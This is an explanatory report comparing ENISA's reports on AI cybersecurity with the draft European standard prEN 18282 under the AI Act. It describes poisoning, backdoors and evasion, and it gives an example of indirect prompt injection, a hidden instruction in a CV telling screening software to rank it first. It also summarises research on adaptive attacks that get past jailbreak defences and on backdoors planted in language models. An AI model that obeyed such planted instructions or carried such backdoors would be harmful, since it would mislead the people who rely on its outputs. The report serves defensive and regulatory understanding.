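# ENISA's reports on the cybersecurity of AI and the draft European standard prEN 18282

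## The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement and the standard drafted to support it

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act) places its strictest product requirements, including cybersecurity, on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs for recruiters, tools that score exams or credit applications, AI in robot-assisted surgery, and safety components in transport networks. The cybersecurity requirement falls on the provider, the company or public body that develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

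Article 15(5) of the Act states the requirement in three sentences and leaves the engineering detail to technical standards. In May 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released for comment a draft standard for this clause, *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), numbered prEN 18282. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had by then published three reports on how to protect AI systems from attack and on where existing standards fell short. The draft covers many of the same topics. Whether it fills the gaps ENISA found, and whether ENISA had any part in filling them, both depend on how much the law had already settled for the drafters.

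### What Article 15(5) requires

The first sentence of Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Accidental faults fall under the robustness requirement, for which the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page mentions backup plans and safeguards against feedback loops, in which a system keeps learning from its own biased outputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, reads both requirements as demands for resilience against disruptions of performance. They differ in whether someone caused the disruption on purpose.

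The second sentence requires technical solutions to suit the circumstances and the risks. For example, a credit-scoring model that only bank staff can query does not need the same defences as a camera system that anyone in the street can try to fool. The third sentence lists five things to guard against. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for each. The Act does not define these five verbs or set a level of resilience that counts as enough.

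Data poisoning, the first item on the list, is tampering with the data a model learns from. For example, an attacker could add mislabelled pictures to the training set of a road-sign recogniser so that it reads any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. The draft's definition, which CEN-CENELEC adapted from an international draft standard, is broader than the Act's wording because it includes data the system consults while in use, such as documents it retrieves before answering.

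Model poisoning is tampering with the model itself or with a ready-made component. For example, the publisher of a language model could hide a behaviour in it that makes recruitment software built on it rank every CV with a certain phrase first. Evasion uses inputs called adversarial examples to make an unaltered model produce wrong outputs in operation. The draft's example is an artificial noise pattern that misleads an image recogniser. Confidentiality attacks extract secrets. A competitor could send a credit-scoring service thousands of invented applications and train a copy on the answers. Other confidentiality attacks reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

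The last item, model flaws, is a weakness rather than an attack. For example, if an exam-scoring model gives too much credit for length, a candidate who finds out can pad an essay to get a higher score. The draft's definition is slightly inconsistent. Its main text covers a weakness "that is exploited", but according to a note beneath it, flaws exist independently of any external attack. On the second reading, a provider has to look for flaws that nobody has exploited yet. This duty is more demanding, and it fits better with a clause that calls for prevention.

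### How a harmonised standard works

A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI writes at the European Commission's request to support a particular EU law. According to a Commission reply to the European Ombudsman, the standards body develops the text, the Commission reviews it and, if the review is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From then on, a provider who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* describes the document before publication of the reference as "merely a European standard" with no special legal status.

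A company that makes CV-sorting software, for example, must show that its product is adequately protected against data poisoning. If it has only the Act to work from, it must decide for itself which defences are appropriate and then persuade an inspector who may disagree. A cited standard gives it clauses on poisoning to work through, with tests to run and records to keep. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, each cited standard will also have an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, so the company can show which requirement each step meets. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that proves compliance another way does so at its own expense and with less certainty about the result.

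For some manufacturers, the standard also affects whether they can avoid an outside assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), they may use that option only if they have also applied standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission itself, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Without a cybersecurity standard or a common specification in its place, the option would be unavailable even if every other standard were ready.

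The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC confine prEN 18282 to problems specific to AI and leave the protection of the surrounding computers, networks and software to other standards. Under recital 76 of the Act, however, providers should also take the underlying ICT infrastructure into account as appropriate. A provider could therefore follow every clause of the draft and still not meet the Act's cybersecurity requirement because it left its servers unsecured.

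High-risk AI systems can also meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of products with digital elements. Under Article 42(3), which the Omnibus added to the AI Act, high-risk systems that fall under the Cyber Resilience Act and meet the conditions in its Article 12(1) are treated as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The rule already existed, and the European Union repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. It applies only to requirements covered by the manufacturer's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act, so it would not apply to data poisoning if the declaration left that out.

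### ENISA and its three reports

ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, has no formal role in this procedure. The EU set up the agency in 2004, and the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gave it a permanent mandate to advise EU institutions and member states, publish guidance and prepare certification schemes. ENISA follows standardisation and encourages the use of standards, but it does not write them. Its reports are not legally binding, and following them does not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

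ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (December 2021) lists threats to machine-learning systems and matches them with security controls, the agency's term for any protective measure. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (March 2023) reviews existing and planned standards and identifies gaps in their coverage. *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (June 2023) groups good practices into three layers: general ICT security, AI-specific measures and the needs of particular sectors. All three reports appeared before the EU adopted the final text of the AI Act in 2024.

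### The structure of the draft

The draft runs to 57 pages in the edition sold by the German standards institute, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and most of its structure follows from Article 15(5). Clause 5 sets up a cybersecurity framework, with headings on how threats, vulnerabilities and measures relate and on the outcomes a provider must reach. The next four clauses cover the analysis of circumstances and risks that the Act calls for. Clause 6 deals with the circumstances (operational context, assets, conditions of deployment), clause 7 with vulnerabilities specific to AI, clause 8 with threats, and clause 9 with the resulting risks and whether to accept them. CEN and CENELEC intend the results to feed into the risk management system that the Act already requires, rather than a separate one.

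Clause 10, on measures, is the longest, at about eleven pages. It covers the five items from Article 15(5) in the Act's order, with a subclause for each of the five verbs under each item, twenty-five in all. A short part on threats to generative AI follows. The free text defines two of the verbs. "Detect" means to identify an attack or an attempted one, and "control" means to limit, contain or manage the consequences over time, a much narrower sense than in ENISA's reports. Clause 11 covers testing, with headings for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Clause 12 lists what the provider must document, including the instructions for use.

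Five annexes follow the main clauses. Only Annex D, on the assets specific to AI, is normative, meaning that a provider has to apply it to claim conformity with the standard. The other four are informative. Annex A gives guidance and examples, Annex B recommends organisational controls such as an AI management system, Annex C covers related standards, and Annex ZA contains the table that links the clauses to the AI Act. The scope covers both organisational and technical solutions, yet Annex B, which has organisational controls in its title, only recommends them. The main clauses may still contain organisational duties.

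The contents list, foreword, introduction, scope and definitions up to number 3.2.35 are free to read. Everything from clause 4 onwards, including every requirement, is available only for purchase, and DIN charges from 149.80 euros. A reader can tell from the headings and page numbers which subjects the standard covers and roughly how much space each gets, but not what a provider must do. For example, according to the scope, the document provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution achieves its goal, but the subclause on acceptance criteria for tests takes up less than a page. That subclause may still be precise, or the criteria may be in other clauses.

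According to the introduction, where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider may use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation. How strict the standard is in practice will therefore depend largely on how critically an assessor reads those justifications. The introduction also states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risk and that the standard's measures do not guarantee protection against every possible attack. Access to the drafting of such standards has also become an issue. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

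### Status of the draft and dates of application

On 7 May 2026, CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The due date in the draft's catalogue record was 27 August 2025, more than eight months earlier. The enquiry period was 7 May to 6 July for Serbia's ISS (2026) and 10 May to 9 July for Finland's SFS (2026), while Germany's DIN took comments until 15 July.

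The draft had not become a standard by the autumn. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry, part of an EU-funded catalogue of ICT standards, lists it as a prEN and gives no result for the enquiry. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, identifies one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and describes the rest as under development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents that standard as one of the first parts of a set of standards that will include cybersecurity.

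The catalogue record for prEN 18282 gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. A second, formal vote normally takes place between enquiry and publication. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of their announcement, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that standards for the AI Act could skip this vote if the enquiry vote was positive. Skipping it would make the January date easier to meet, but the standard would still need the Commission's review and a reference in the Official Journal.

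Most of the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the sector laws of Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Union cited the late arrival of standards as one reason for the delay. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 15.

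Some systems will meet the requirement later, in another form, or not at all. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements for machinery into the machinery rules instead. For other Annex I products, it may limit the application of individual articles, including Article 15, where sector law already protects people at least as well.

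If the standard is published on schedule, providers of Annex III systems will have the finished text for less than eleven months before the requirement applies to them. The presumption of conformity will begin only after the Commission has reviewed the standard, so they will have it for even less time before that date.

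## ENISA's two practical guides, from 2021 and June 2023

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) came out eight months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. ENISA wrote it mainly for teams that build machine-learning systems, which learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The June 2023 guide also covers the computers a model runs on and the industry that uses it. The draft standard is closer in subject to the 2021 guide.

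### How the 2021 guide works

ENISA reviewed more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security. It classified 40 commonly used algorithms by how they learn and what kind of data they take, because some attacks work only on certain kinds of algorithm. For example, an attacker can tamper with labels only if the algorithm learns from labelled examples. ENISA took the threats from its own 2020 report and added to them from newer research. It drew general security measures from ISO 27001 and 27002, the international standards for managing information security, and from NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of controls.

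An expert group commented on each stage of the work. According to ENISA's announcement of the guide, the group's members came from the Commission, Europol, the European Defence Agency, ETSI, universities and industry, among others. The guide is a review of other people's research, and ENISA did not test the controls itself.

The guide links each threat to the vulnerabilities that make it possible, and each vulnerability to one or more controls. It has six main threats:

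- evasion
- "oracle" attacks, in which someone learns about a model by querying it
- poisoning
- disclosure of the model or its data
- compromise of components, such as a software library
- failure or malfunction

Seven sub-threats cover narrower cases, such as tampering with labels or failing to report an incident.

Of the 37 controls, 11 are organisational, 10 are technical and 16 are specific to machine learning. The organisational and technical controls, more than half the total, are measures ENISA regards as conventional, such as giving each user only the access rights their role requires. ENISA included them because measures specific to machine learning "would only give a partial picture" of the work needed.

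### Poisoning, from threat to control

ENISA defines poisoning as altering data or a model to change an algorithm's behaviour in a way the attacker chooses. The attacker may want to sabotage the results or plant a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a particular trigger. The guide lists eleven vulnerabilities for this threat and matches thirteen controls to them. Four of these pairs of vulnerability and control apply to the road-sign recogniser that an attacker has trained to classify any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit.

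One vulnerability is the use of unsafe data or models from elsewhere, and the control is to make sure that sources are reliable. For example, a team that wants labelled pictures from a public library should ask whether it can trust the contributors and their labels. ENISA gives little help with that judgement, as the only example in its annex on implementation is the general one of keeping an inventory of connections to external systems.

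If nobody looks for poisoned samples in the training data, the guide recommends cleaning the data. One technique is RONI ("reject on negative impact"), in which the team trains the model with and without a sample and discards the sample if it makes the model less accurate. RONI works better against sabotage than against the sticker backdoor, because a model with a backdoor still reads ordinary signs correctly. ENISA also suggests having people check the most important data.

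A team may also fail to check the finished model. ENISA recommends testing for poisoning before release and at regular intervals afterwards, for example with a technique called STRIP. The tester blends a picture with several others and watches how much the model's answers vary. An ordinary stop sign will get different answers as the blend changes. If the sticker triggers a backdoor, the answer will tend to stay "speed limit" whatever the tester mixes in. ENISA warns that STRIP can take a lot of computing time and may not be feasible for large datasets. STRIP also can't reveal the backdoor without a picture that contains the trigger, and testers who don't know about the sticker may not have one.

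The fourth vulnerability is too little training data. In a larger dataset, the poisoned pictures make up a smaller share and have less effect. According to ENISA, adding data helps more against attacks that lower a model's general performance than against backdoors, and the extra data must come from reliable sources. Three of the four controls are therefore of limited use against the sticker, which makes it very important to keep poisoned pictures out of the training data.

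### Poisoning in the draft

CEN-CENELEC's draft covers data poisoning in clause 10.1 and model poisoning in clause 10.2, in about five pages altogether. The comparison with ENISA's controls uses only the draft's headings, so it can suggest where each control would fit but not what the draft requires. Vetting sources would fit under "prevent", and cleaning data under "prevent" or "detect". STRIP would fit under "detect" or in clause 11.4, which covers testing resistance to poisoning.

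Another of ENISA's controls, a more resilient model design, may fit the draft's narrow sense of "control". The guide's example is bagging, in which a team trains several models on different samples of the data and combines their outputs. Bagging limits the damage from poisoned data but does not keep such data out.

The guide and the draft differ most clearly on what happens after a team discovers an attack. If the maker of the road-sign recogniser finds the stickered pictures three months after release, it has to decide whether to withdraw the product, which earlier version is safe to go back to and whom to warn. None of the thirteen controls that ENISA matches to poisoning deals directly with these decisions. The guide has a general control on responding to incidents, but matches it to evasion. The draft has separate headings for "respond" and "resolve" under both kinds of poisoning, where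 these decisions could be covered.

### Where the threat lists differ

The table lists each of ENISA's six threats next to the closest part of the draft. The last two rows cover subjects that have a heading in the draft but no separate entry in ENISA's list.

| ENISA's 2021 threat | Nearest part of the draft | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Clause 10.3, adversarial attacks or model evasion | Definitions and heading |
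| Oracle | Clause 10.4, confidentiality attacks | Definition and heading |
| Poisoning | Clauses 10.1 and 10.2 | Definition (data poisoning) and headings |
| Model or data disclosure | Clause 10.4, for deliberate attacks | Definition and heading |
| Compromise of components | Clause 10.2, for pre-trained components | Scope and heading |
| Failure or malfunction, including denial of service | No heading in clause 10 | Headings |
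| No entry | Clause 10.5, model flaws | Heading |
| No entry | Clause 10.6, generative AI; definitions of prompt injection | Definitions and heading |

The two lists are similar on evasion. ENISA has a sub-threat for attackers who know the model's internal workings and can calculate which small change to an input will mislead it. Attackers without this knowledge can train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it and try them on the real one. The draft's part on adversarial testing has a subclause on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, which appears to cover the same distinction.

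ENISA's "oracle" attacks and the draft's confidentiality attacks differ mainly in name. Both cover the same techniques: model extraction (copying the model), membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) and model inversion (reconstructing that data). ENISA notes that oracle attacks could count as a kind of disclosure. The draft adds a newer target, the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a language model).

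ENISA's disclosure threat is also wider in another way, because it includes accidental leaks. For example, a hospital might give patient records to the company that trains its model, and an employee of that company might leave them unprotected. The draft's definition requires an attack, so such a leak would fall under conventional cybersecurity or data protection law.

Denial of service means making a system unavailable. ENISA includes a form specific to machine learning, the "sponge example", an input built to make a model compute for much longer than usual. An applicant could, for instance, submit a CV designed to tie up a recruiter's screening software. Clause 10 of the draft has no heading for this, but clause 8.3, on the scope of AI-specific threats, may cover it, since the draft's definitions of risk and incident mention availability. Even if the draft doesn't cover sponge examples,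 a provider would be unwise to ignore them, because they are arguably attempts to alter a system's performance, which the first sentence of Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand.

Prompt injection is the main addition in the draft. In a direct injection, an attacker types instructions into an AI system to make it act against its intended use. In an indirect one, the attacker hides the instructions in material that the system will read later, such as a CV with an instruction in white text for the screening software to rank it first. The 40 algorithms in ENISA's guide include GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, but the guide's threat table has no entry for hidden instructions. The guide appeared almost a year before ChatGPT brought such models into wide use. The draft's own treatment looks short. Clause 10.6, on generative AI, takes up about a page at most and, unlike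 the five subclauses before it, has no separate headings for the five verbs.

### Untested controls and their costs

In its summary, ENISA describes its controls as "not validated in depth, nor standardised in how they should be implemented". It calls for benchmarks that would let developers compare defences, and wants these benchmarks enforced so that people use the best-performing ones. It also warns that attackers who adapt can get around some controls. The annex on implementation supports this caution, since it gives no practical example for four of the 37 controls.

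CEN-CENELEC faced a similar problem when drafting requirements. According to the draft's introduction, techniques for AI cybersecurity are still evolving and "cannot be equally mature or available" for every type of system. A standard that requires providers to test for poisoning cannot make a weak test reliable. A reader of ENISA's guide who buys the draft should first check whether clause 11 names tests and thresholds or leaves the choice to the provider.

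ENISA also found that many controls have drawbacks. Differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data, can greatly reduce performance. Adding random noise to inputs makes a model harder to manipulate but may also make it perform worse in normal use. Making a model's decisions easier to understand can also make them easier to attack.

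If a credit-scoring service returns only "approved" or "refused" instead of a precise probability, for example, an attacker learns less from each query, but so does the bank employee who has to explain the decision. The gain in security may also be small. ENISA notes that attackers often need very little information and can sometimes make up for missing information with more queries. It advises assessing the risks of the particular use and keeping the defences in proportion to them.

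ENISA returned to the subject in 2023 with two case studies, on forecasting electricity demand and on medical imaging. ENISA's *Is Secure and Trusted AI Possible?* reports that, in these cases, improving security and privacy can often reduce performance. Article 15 of the AI Act requires both accuracy and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, so a diagnostic model that is hard to attack but misses tumours would not comply.

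### The three layers of the 2023 framework

The second guide, *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), collected good practices for use until the standards for the AI Act were ready. The Commission had asked ENISA for help with this, and Polemi and Praça expected that the standards would probably not be ready when the Act came into force. They also thought that ENISA's earlier studies did not fully cover an AI system's infrastructure, its supply chain or its life from concept to retirement.

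Their framework has three layers, and the maker of the road-sign recogniser would need all of them:

- **Layer I, cybersecurity foundations**, covers the ordinary computers, networks and software around the AI. The company would carry out a risk analysis and use ISO 27002 to protect the servers that hold its training pictures.
- **Layer II, AI-specific cybersecurity**, covers attacks on the model and its data. Here the company would clean the pictures and check the model for poisoning.
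- **Layer III, sector-specific cybersecurity**, covers the industry in which the system operates. For cars, the framework refers to a joint study by ENISA and the Commission's research centre, which includes a scenario in which attackers poison the data for stop-sign detection.

Layer II relies heavily on the 2021 guide. Polemi and Praça repeat five of its six main threats and leave out oracle attacks without explaining why. They do not add prompt injection, although ENISA presented the framework at a conference that also discussed the security of AI chatbots. They also include what they call social threats, such as bias and lack of fairness. The draft is narrower on this point, since it deals with malicious third parties and, according to its introduction, does not replace requirements on matters such as data governance or fundamental rights.

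Layer III is the least detailed. It covers energy, health, cars and telecommunications, the sectors for which ENISA found relevant guidelines, and much of it consists of reading lists. The telecommunications part mostly describes what network operators use AI for, such as predicting faults, and has little on how to protect that AI. The two case studies are more detailed. According to the European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*, ENISA published them because each field has its own requirements and threats.

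### The survey of national authorities

Polemi and Praça also asked national authorities for cybersecurity or AI how they were preparing to enforce the coming rules. The questionnaire had 30 questions, 14 of them mandatory. Ten authorities answered, but the report does not include the number that received it. Polemi and Praça concluded that the authorities' readiness was low.

The answers were most encouraging on education and guidance. Most respondents worked with universities or similar bodies on cybersecurity, and two had published guidance on managing security risks over the life of an AI system. None reported a course module on AI security. Three had environments where companies could test their products, but these were for information technology in general.

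There was much less to report on supervision. Most of the authorities had not yet told companies what cybersecurity requirements their AI products should meet, and several expected the AI Act to provide guidance. No authority described an AI-specific method for evaluating the security of these systems, or auditors or certification bodies set up to evaluate it. Three said that AI incidents would go through the normal reporting procedures. Only one country had a register in which public bodies and larger companies record the AI systems they operate and the measures they take to keep them safe.

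Ten answers from an unknown number of authorities cannot give a reliable picture of the EU. Authorities with something to report may also have been more likely to reply, in which case actual readiness was even lower. The AI Act was still a proposal at the time, so nobody yet had a duty to enforce it. The results are a weak guide to the position in 2026, but they do suggest why authorities would want a standard. An inspector with no method for judging whether a model is secure can at least check a provider's work against a common list of steps and tests.

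### What the draft leaves to other standards

The draft corresponds to Layer II. It leaves out conventional cybersecurity and, according to CEN-CENELEC's project description, is not specific to any sector. Providers can still account for sector-specific risks under clause 6, where they describe the system's operational context. A maker of medical scanners and a maker of recruitment software would work through the same clauses but reach different conclusions about which threats matter. The draft does not appear to include industry-specific guidance like that in Layer III.

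ENISA's guides and prEN 18282 agree on the substance of conventional cybersecurity. The draft's introduction acknowledges that an AI system's security also depends on the infrastructure beneath it, and Annex B recommends that organisations include AI in their general information security management. However, ENISA's guides recommend handling conventional and AI-specific security together, while the draft separates them.

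The division avoids repeating rules that already exist, but it leaves out attacks on ordinary infrastructure, which may be more common than attacks on the model itself. Polemi and Praça cite a 2022 study by Grosse and colleagues, who surveyed 139 people working with machine learning in industry. Most of the attacks respondents reported were on ordinary infrastructure. Only about three people (2.1 per cent) reported evasion, and about two (1.4 per cent) reported poisoning. The sample is small, and victims may not notice a poisoned model, so the true figures could be higher. Even so, a company that protects its model but neglects its servers is probably still exposed to the easier kind of attack.

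The boundary between AI-specific and conventional cybersecurity is also unclear in places. The draft defines conventional cybersecurity only as "non-AI-specific cybersecurity", which does not help with measures that serve both purposes, such as limiting who can change the training data. ENISA classes access rights as an organisational control but matches them to poisoning, because an employee with too much access could slip in the stickered pictures. In the draft, the same measure could come under "prevent" in clause 10.1 or fall outside the standard. A provider that assumes the wrong reading could end up with no rule on access to its training data.

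## The gaps ENISA found in March 2023 and what the draft does about each

ENISA published its review of standards three months before the multilayer framework. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) identified several gaps and made eight recommendations, based on the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The proposal's cybersecurity clause named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, but not model poisoning or confidentiality attacks. It also used only two of the five verbs in the later text, "prevent" and "control". CEN-CENELEC therefore wrote the draft for a broader legal requirement than the one ENISA had studied.

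### AI as software

Bezombes and colleagues assume that AI is essentially software, so measures that protect software can also protect AI. They name three general standards. ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, on information security, help with all three classic goals of security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. ISO 9001, on quality management, helps mainly with integrity and availability. For example, a company that already checks the quality of its materials under ISO 9001 can check its training data in the same way, which gives some protection against poisoning.

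These standards were not written with AI in mind, so developers may not recognise the parts that apply to them. For example, a developer searching for help with data poisoning could miss a measure that works because a quality standard would refer to "data manipulation" instead. Bezombes and colleagues recommended that standards bodies write guidance to make such links clear.

The draft makes this link, but it helps little. In a note to the definition of data poisoning, CEN-CENELEC give "data manipulation" as another name for it and refer to ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the size of software. Its definition of the term covers almost any processing of data, harmless or not. Annex B is closer to what ENISA wanted, because one of its headings is about applying good software engineering practice to AI, but the whole annex of recommendations fits on one page.

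Bezombes and colleagues did not think guidance would be enough. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to organisations, not to individual systems. A recruitment software company can be certified for managing its security well even if an applicant can fool its CV-ranking model. Some models are also opaque, so the usual software quality checks are harder to apply. Researchers were still working on defences against poisoning and evasion, and often tested them under such different conditions that nobody could compare the results.

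### The different conclusion of June 2023

In the multilayer framework, Polemi and Praça wrote that "no new standards or legislative instruments are needed". They called instead for guidelines, good practices and tools to help people evaluate the security of AI. This appears to contradict the March report, which recommended developing standards on assessors' skills and tools and making existing standards reflect how machine learning works.

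The sentence's position does not fully explain the difference. The sentence is in Layer I, the framework's section on general cybersecurity, shortly after a review of EU security laws, so it could be about conventional cybersecurity alone. But it is part of a list of challenges that AI adds, such as assessing the risks of systems that keep changing. Polemi and Praça may have taken the standards already in preparation for granted, since their summary mentions that work on standards for the AI Act had begun.

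Both reports build on existing standards and found that methods for evaluating AI security were missing or incomplete. They differ on the remedy, which matters to providers because following a guideline gives no presumption of conformity. ENISA as a whole was not against new standards in 2023, since the announcement of its case studies lists "standardised frameworks to assess privacy and confidentiality" among the needs for further research.

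### Shared terms for attacks

The March report's first recommendation was a common vocabulary for AI security, including a classification of attacks. Clause 3 of the draft, which covers terms, is about nine pages long. The free part defines data poisoning, model evasion, confidentiality attacks and both kinds of prompt injection, so that providers, testers and inspectors can use these terms to mean the same things.

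The definitions of data poisoning and indirect prompt injection overlap, since both can involve material that a system retrieves while in use. If an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions among the files that recruitment software consults, both definitions apply. The provider then has to decide whether to follow clause 10.1, the much shorter clause 10.6 on generative AI, or both.

The draft also defines risk twice. The AI Act's definition combines the probability of harm with its severity. The definition of cybersecurity risk, which CEN-CENELEC adapted from the Cyber Resilience Act, combines the probability of an incident with the size of the loss or disruption, and a note to it refers to harm to an organisation. If someone tampered with a bank's credit-scoring model so that it refused applicants from one district, the bank might lose little even though the applicants lost a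 great deal. A provider that considered only its own losses or its customer's would rank this risk too low. The draft's introduction supports a broader view of risk, as it mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights.

### Analysis of the individual system

A provider cannot tell from a list of attacks which ones matter for its product. Bezombes and colleagues recommended basing security requirements on an analysis of each system, with sector-specific standards where necessary. Attacks often rely on a small set of vulnerabilities specific to one field or application, so a system with a general certificate may still have them.

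Clauses 6 to 9 of the draft, which take up about six pages, appear to address the main part of this recommendation. Clauses 7 and 8 have subclauses on linking vulnerabilities and threats to measures, which should stop a provider from listing threats in one document and choosing defences in another without connecting them.

The definition of "circumstances" could cause trouble. CEN-CENELEC use the word for short-term conditions and "environment" for long-term factors. If anyone in the street can always approach a camera system, that is part of its environment. But clause 6, on "relevant circumstances", has a heading for operational context, where a provider would expect to describe this kind of fact.

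The wider risk management process has its own draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). ENISA's recommendation on sector standards is still unmet, because prEN 18282 applies to all sectors alike.

### Metrics and tests

Machine-learning models make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so a provider needs a way to tell an ordinary error from a sign of tampering. Bezombes and colleagues suggested metrics with known thresholds. For a road-sign recogniser, recall is the share of real stop signs that it finds, and precision is the share of its stop-sign reports that are correct. If recall has always been about 98 per cent and suddenly falls to 90 per cent, the provider has reason to investigate.

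Such a check works better against large-scale attacks than against targeted ones. The yellow-sticker backdoor, for example, would hardly change average recall, because very few signs have the sticker. Bezombes and colleagues therefore treated reliable metrics as a starting point for more advanced measurements. They also wanted standards to cover testing during development and the use of other components to limit failures. For example, a supervising system can shut down a self-driving car in abnormal conditions.

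Clause 11 of the draft, about three pages long, directly addresses the gap in testing. It is less certain whether the draft addresses the gap in metrics, because the freely available text does not show whether clause 11.9, on acceptance criteria, contains figures, a method for choosing them or only a requirement to set some.

The draft has no normative references, so it does not oblige providers to apply any other standard, and any binding threshold would have to be in the draft itself. Other standards could still help. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists ISO/IEC 24029, a published series on the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI that was still in development in July.

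A single threshold for road signs and CVs would make little sense, so providers need some freedom. But if clause 11.9 leaves the choice entirely to them, two makers of similar products could use different measures and both claim conformity. Buyers and inspectors would then be unable to compare the results, which is the same difficulty ENISA found in research.

### Traceability of data and components

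Traceability, or lineage, is a record of where data and model components came from and how they changed. If the maker of the road-sign recogniser finds pictures with yellow stickers in its training data, the record would show who supplied them and which versions of the model were trained on them. Bezombes and colleagues found that the lack of such records affected most threats, because developers combine data from many sources and reuse other people's components.

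ENISA was inconsistent about why traceability is a gap. In its main analysis, it says existing standards do not fully address traceability. In its conclusions, it says various standards and drafts cover traceability "well", but that it remains largely unaddressed in practice. If the conclusions are right, getting developers to use existing standards would help more than adding a clause to another one. The conclusions give two examples, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality. Both were drafts at the time, and Portail Qualité now lists both as published.

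The draft appears to address traceability only in part. The normative Annex D has about two pages on AI-specific assets, and clause 6.3 also covers assets. A provider needs an inventory before it can trace anything, but a list of datasets does not show where each one came from. None of the documentation headings in clause 12 refers to the origin of data or components, although clauses 10.1 and 10.2 may cover it under "prevent".

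Another draft standard, prEN 18284, is about the quality and governance of datasets and may cover the lineage of data. It is harder to tell which standard would cover the lineage of models. None of the titles on the Luxembourg list refers to the origin of ready-made model components, which a provider would need to know after an attack through a supplier.

### Immature defences and principle 3

Bezombes and colleagues warned that standards could not fully specify defences that researchers were still developing, such as those against data poisoning and adversarial examples, two of the attacks named in the proposed AI Act. They recommended funding for research and systematic benchmarks.

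CEN-CENELEC addresses this with principle 3 in the introduction, which lets a provider justify alternatives to a technique that is "not reasonably attainable". For example, if a method for finding poisoned pictures takes too much computing time, the maker of the road-sign recogniser could accept pictures only from suppliers it has vetted, check a sample by hand and explain its choice. The principle allows CEN-CENELEC to publish a standard before the research is finished.

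The free text does not explain what makes a technique unattainable, so a small company might argue that cost is enough. Principle 3 also does not require the alternative to work as well as the technique it replaces. The principle's legal weight is unclear too, because introductions to standards do not normally contain requirements or permissions, yet this one tells readers to interpret and apply the whole document according to its principles.

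Much may depend on these justifications. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get a language model past its safety rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most defences. A provider that tests only with well-known attacks could therefore pass its own test and still have a weak defence, which is why clause 11.5.4 of the draft, on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, will be important.

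In another paper from October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of different sizes on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every model, even though the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Adding clean data, one of ENISA's suggestions in 2021, may therefore do little against backdoors in language models.

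If no attainable technique protects a system well, a provider can, under Principle 3, record its reasons for choosing a weaker one, and an inspector can challenge those reasons. This does not close the gap, because the system is no harder to attack. Limiting the damage then becomes more important. A recruiter could, for instance, have staff read a random selection of the CVs that the software ranked last.

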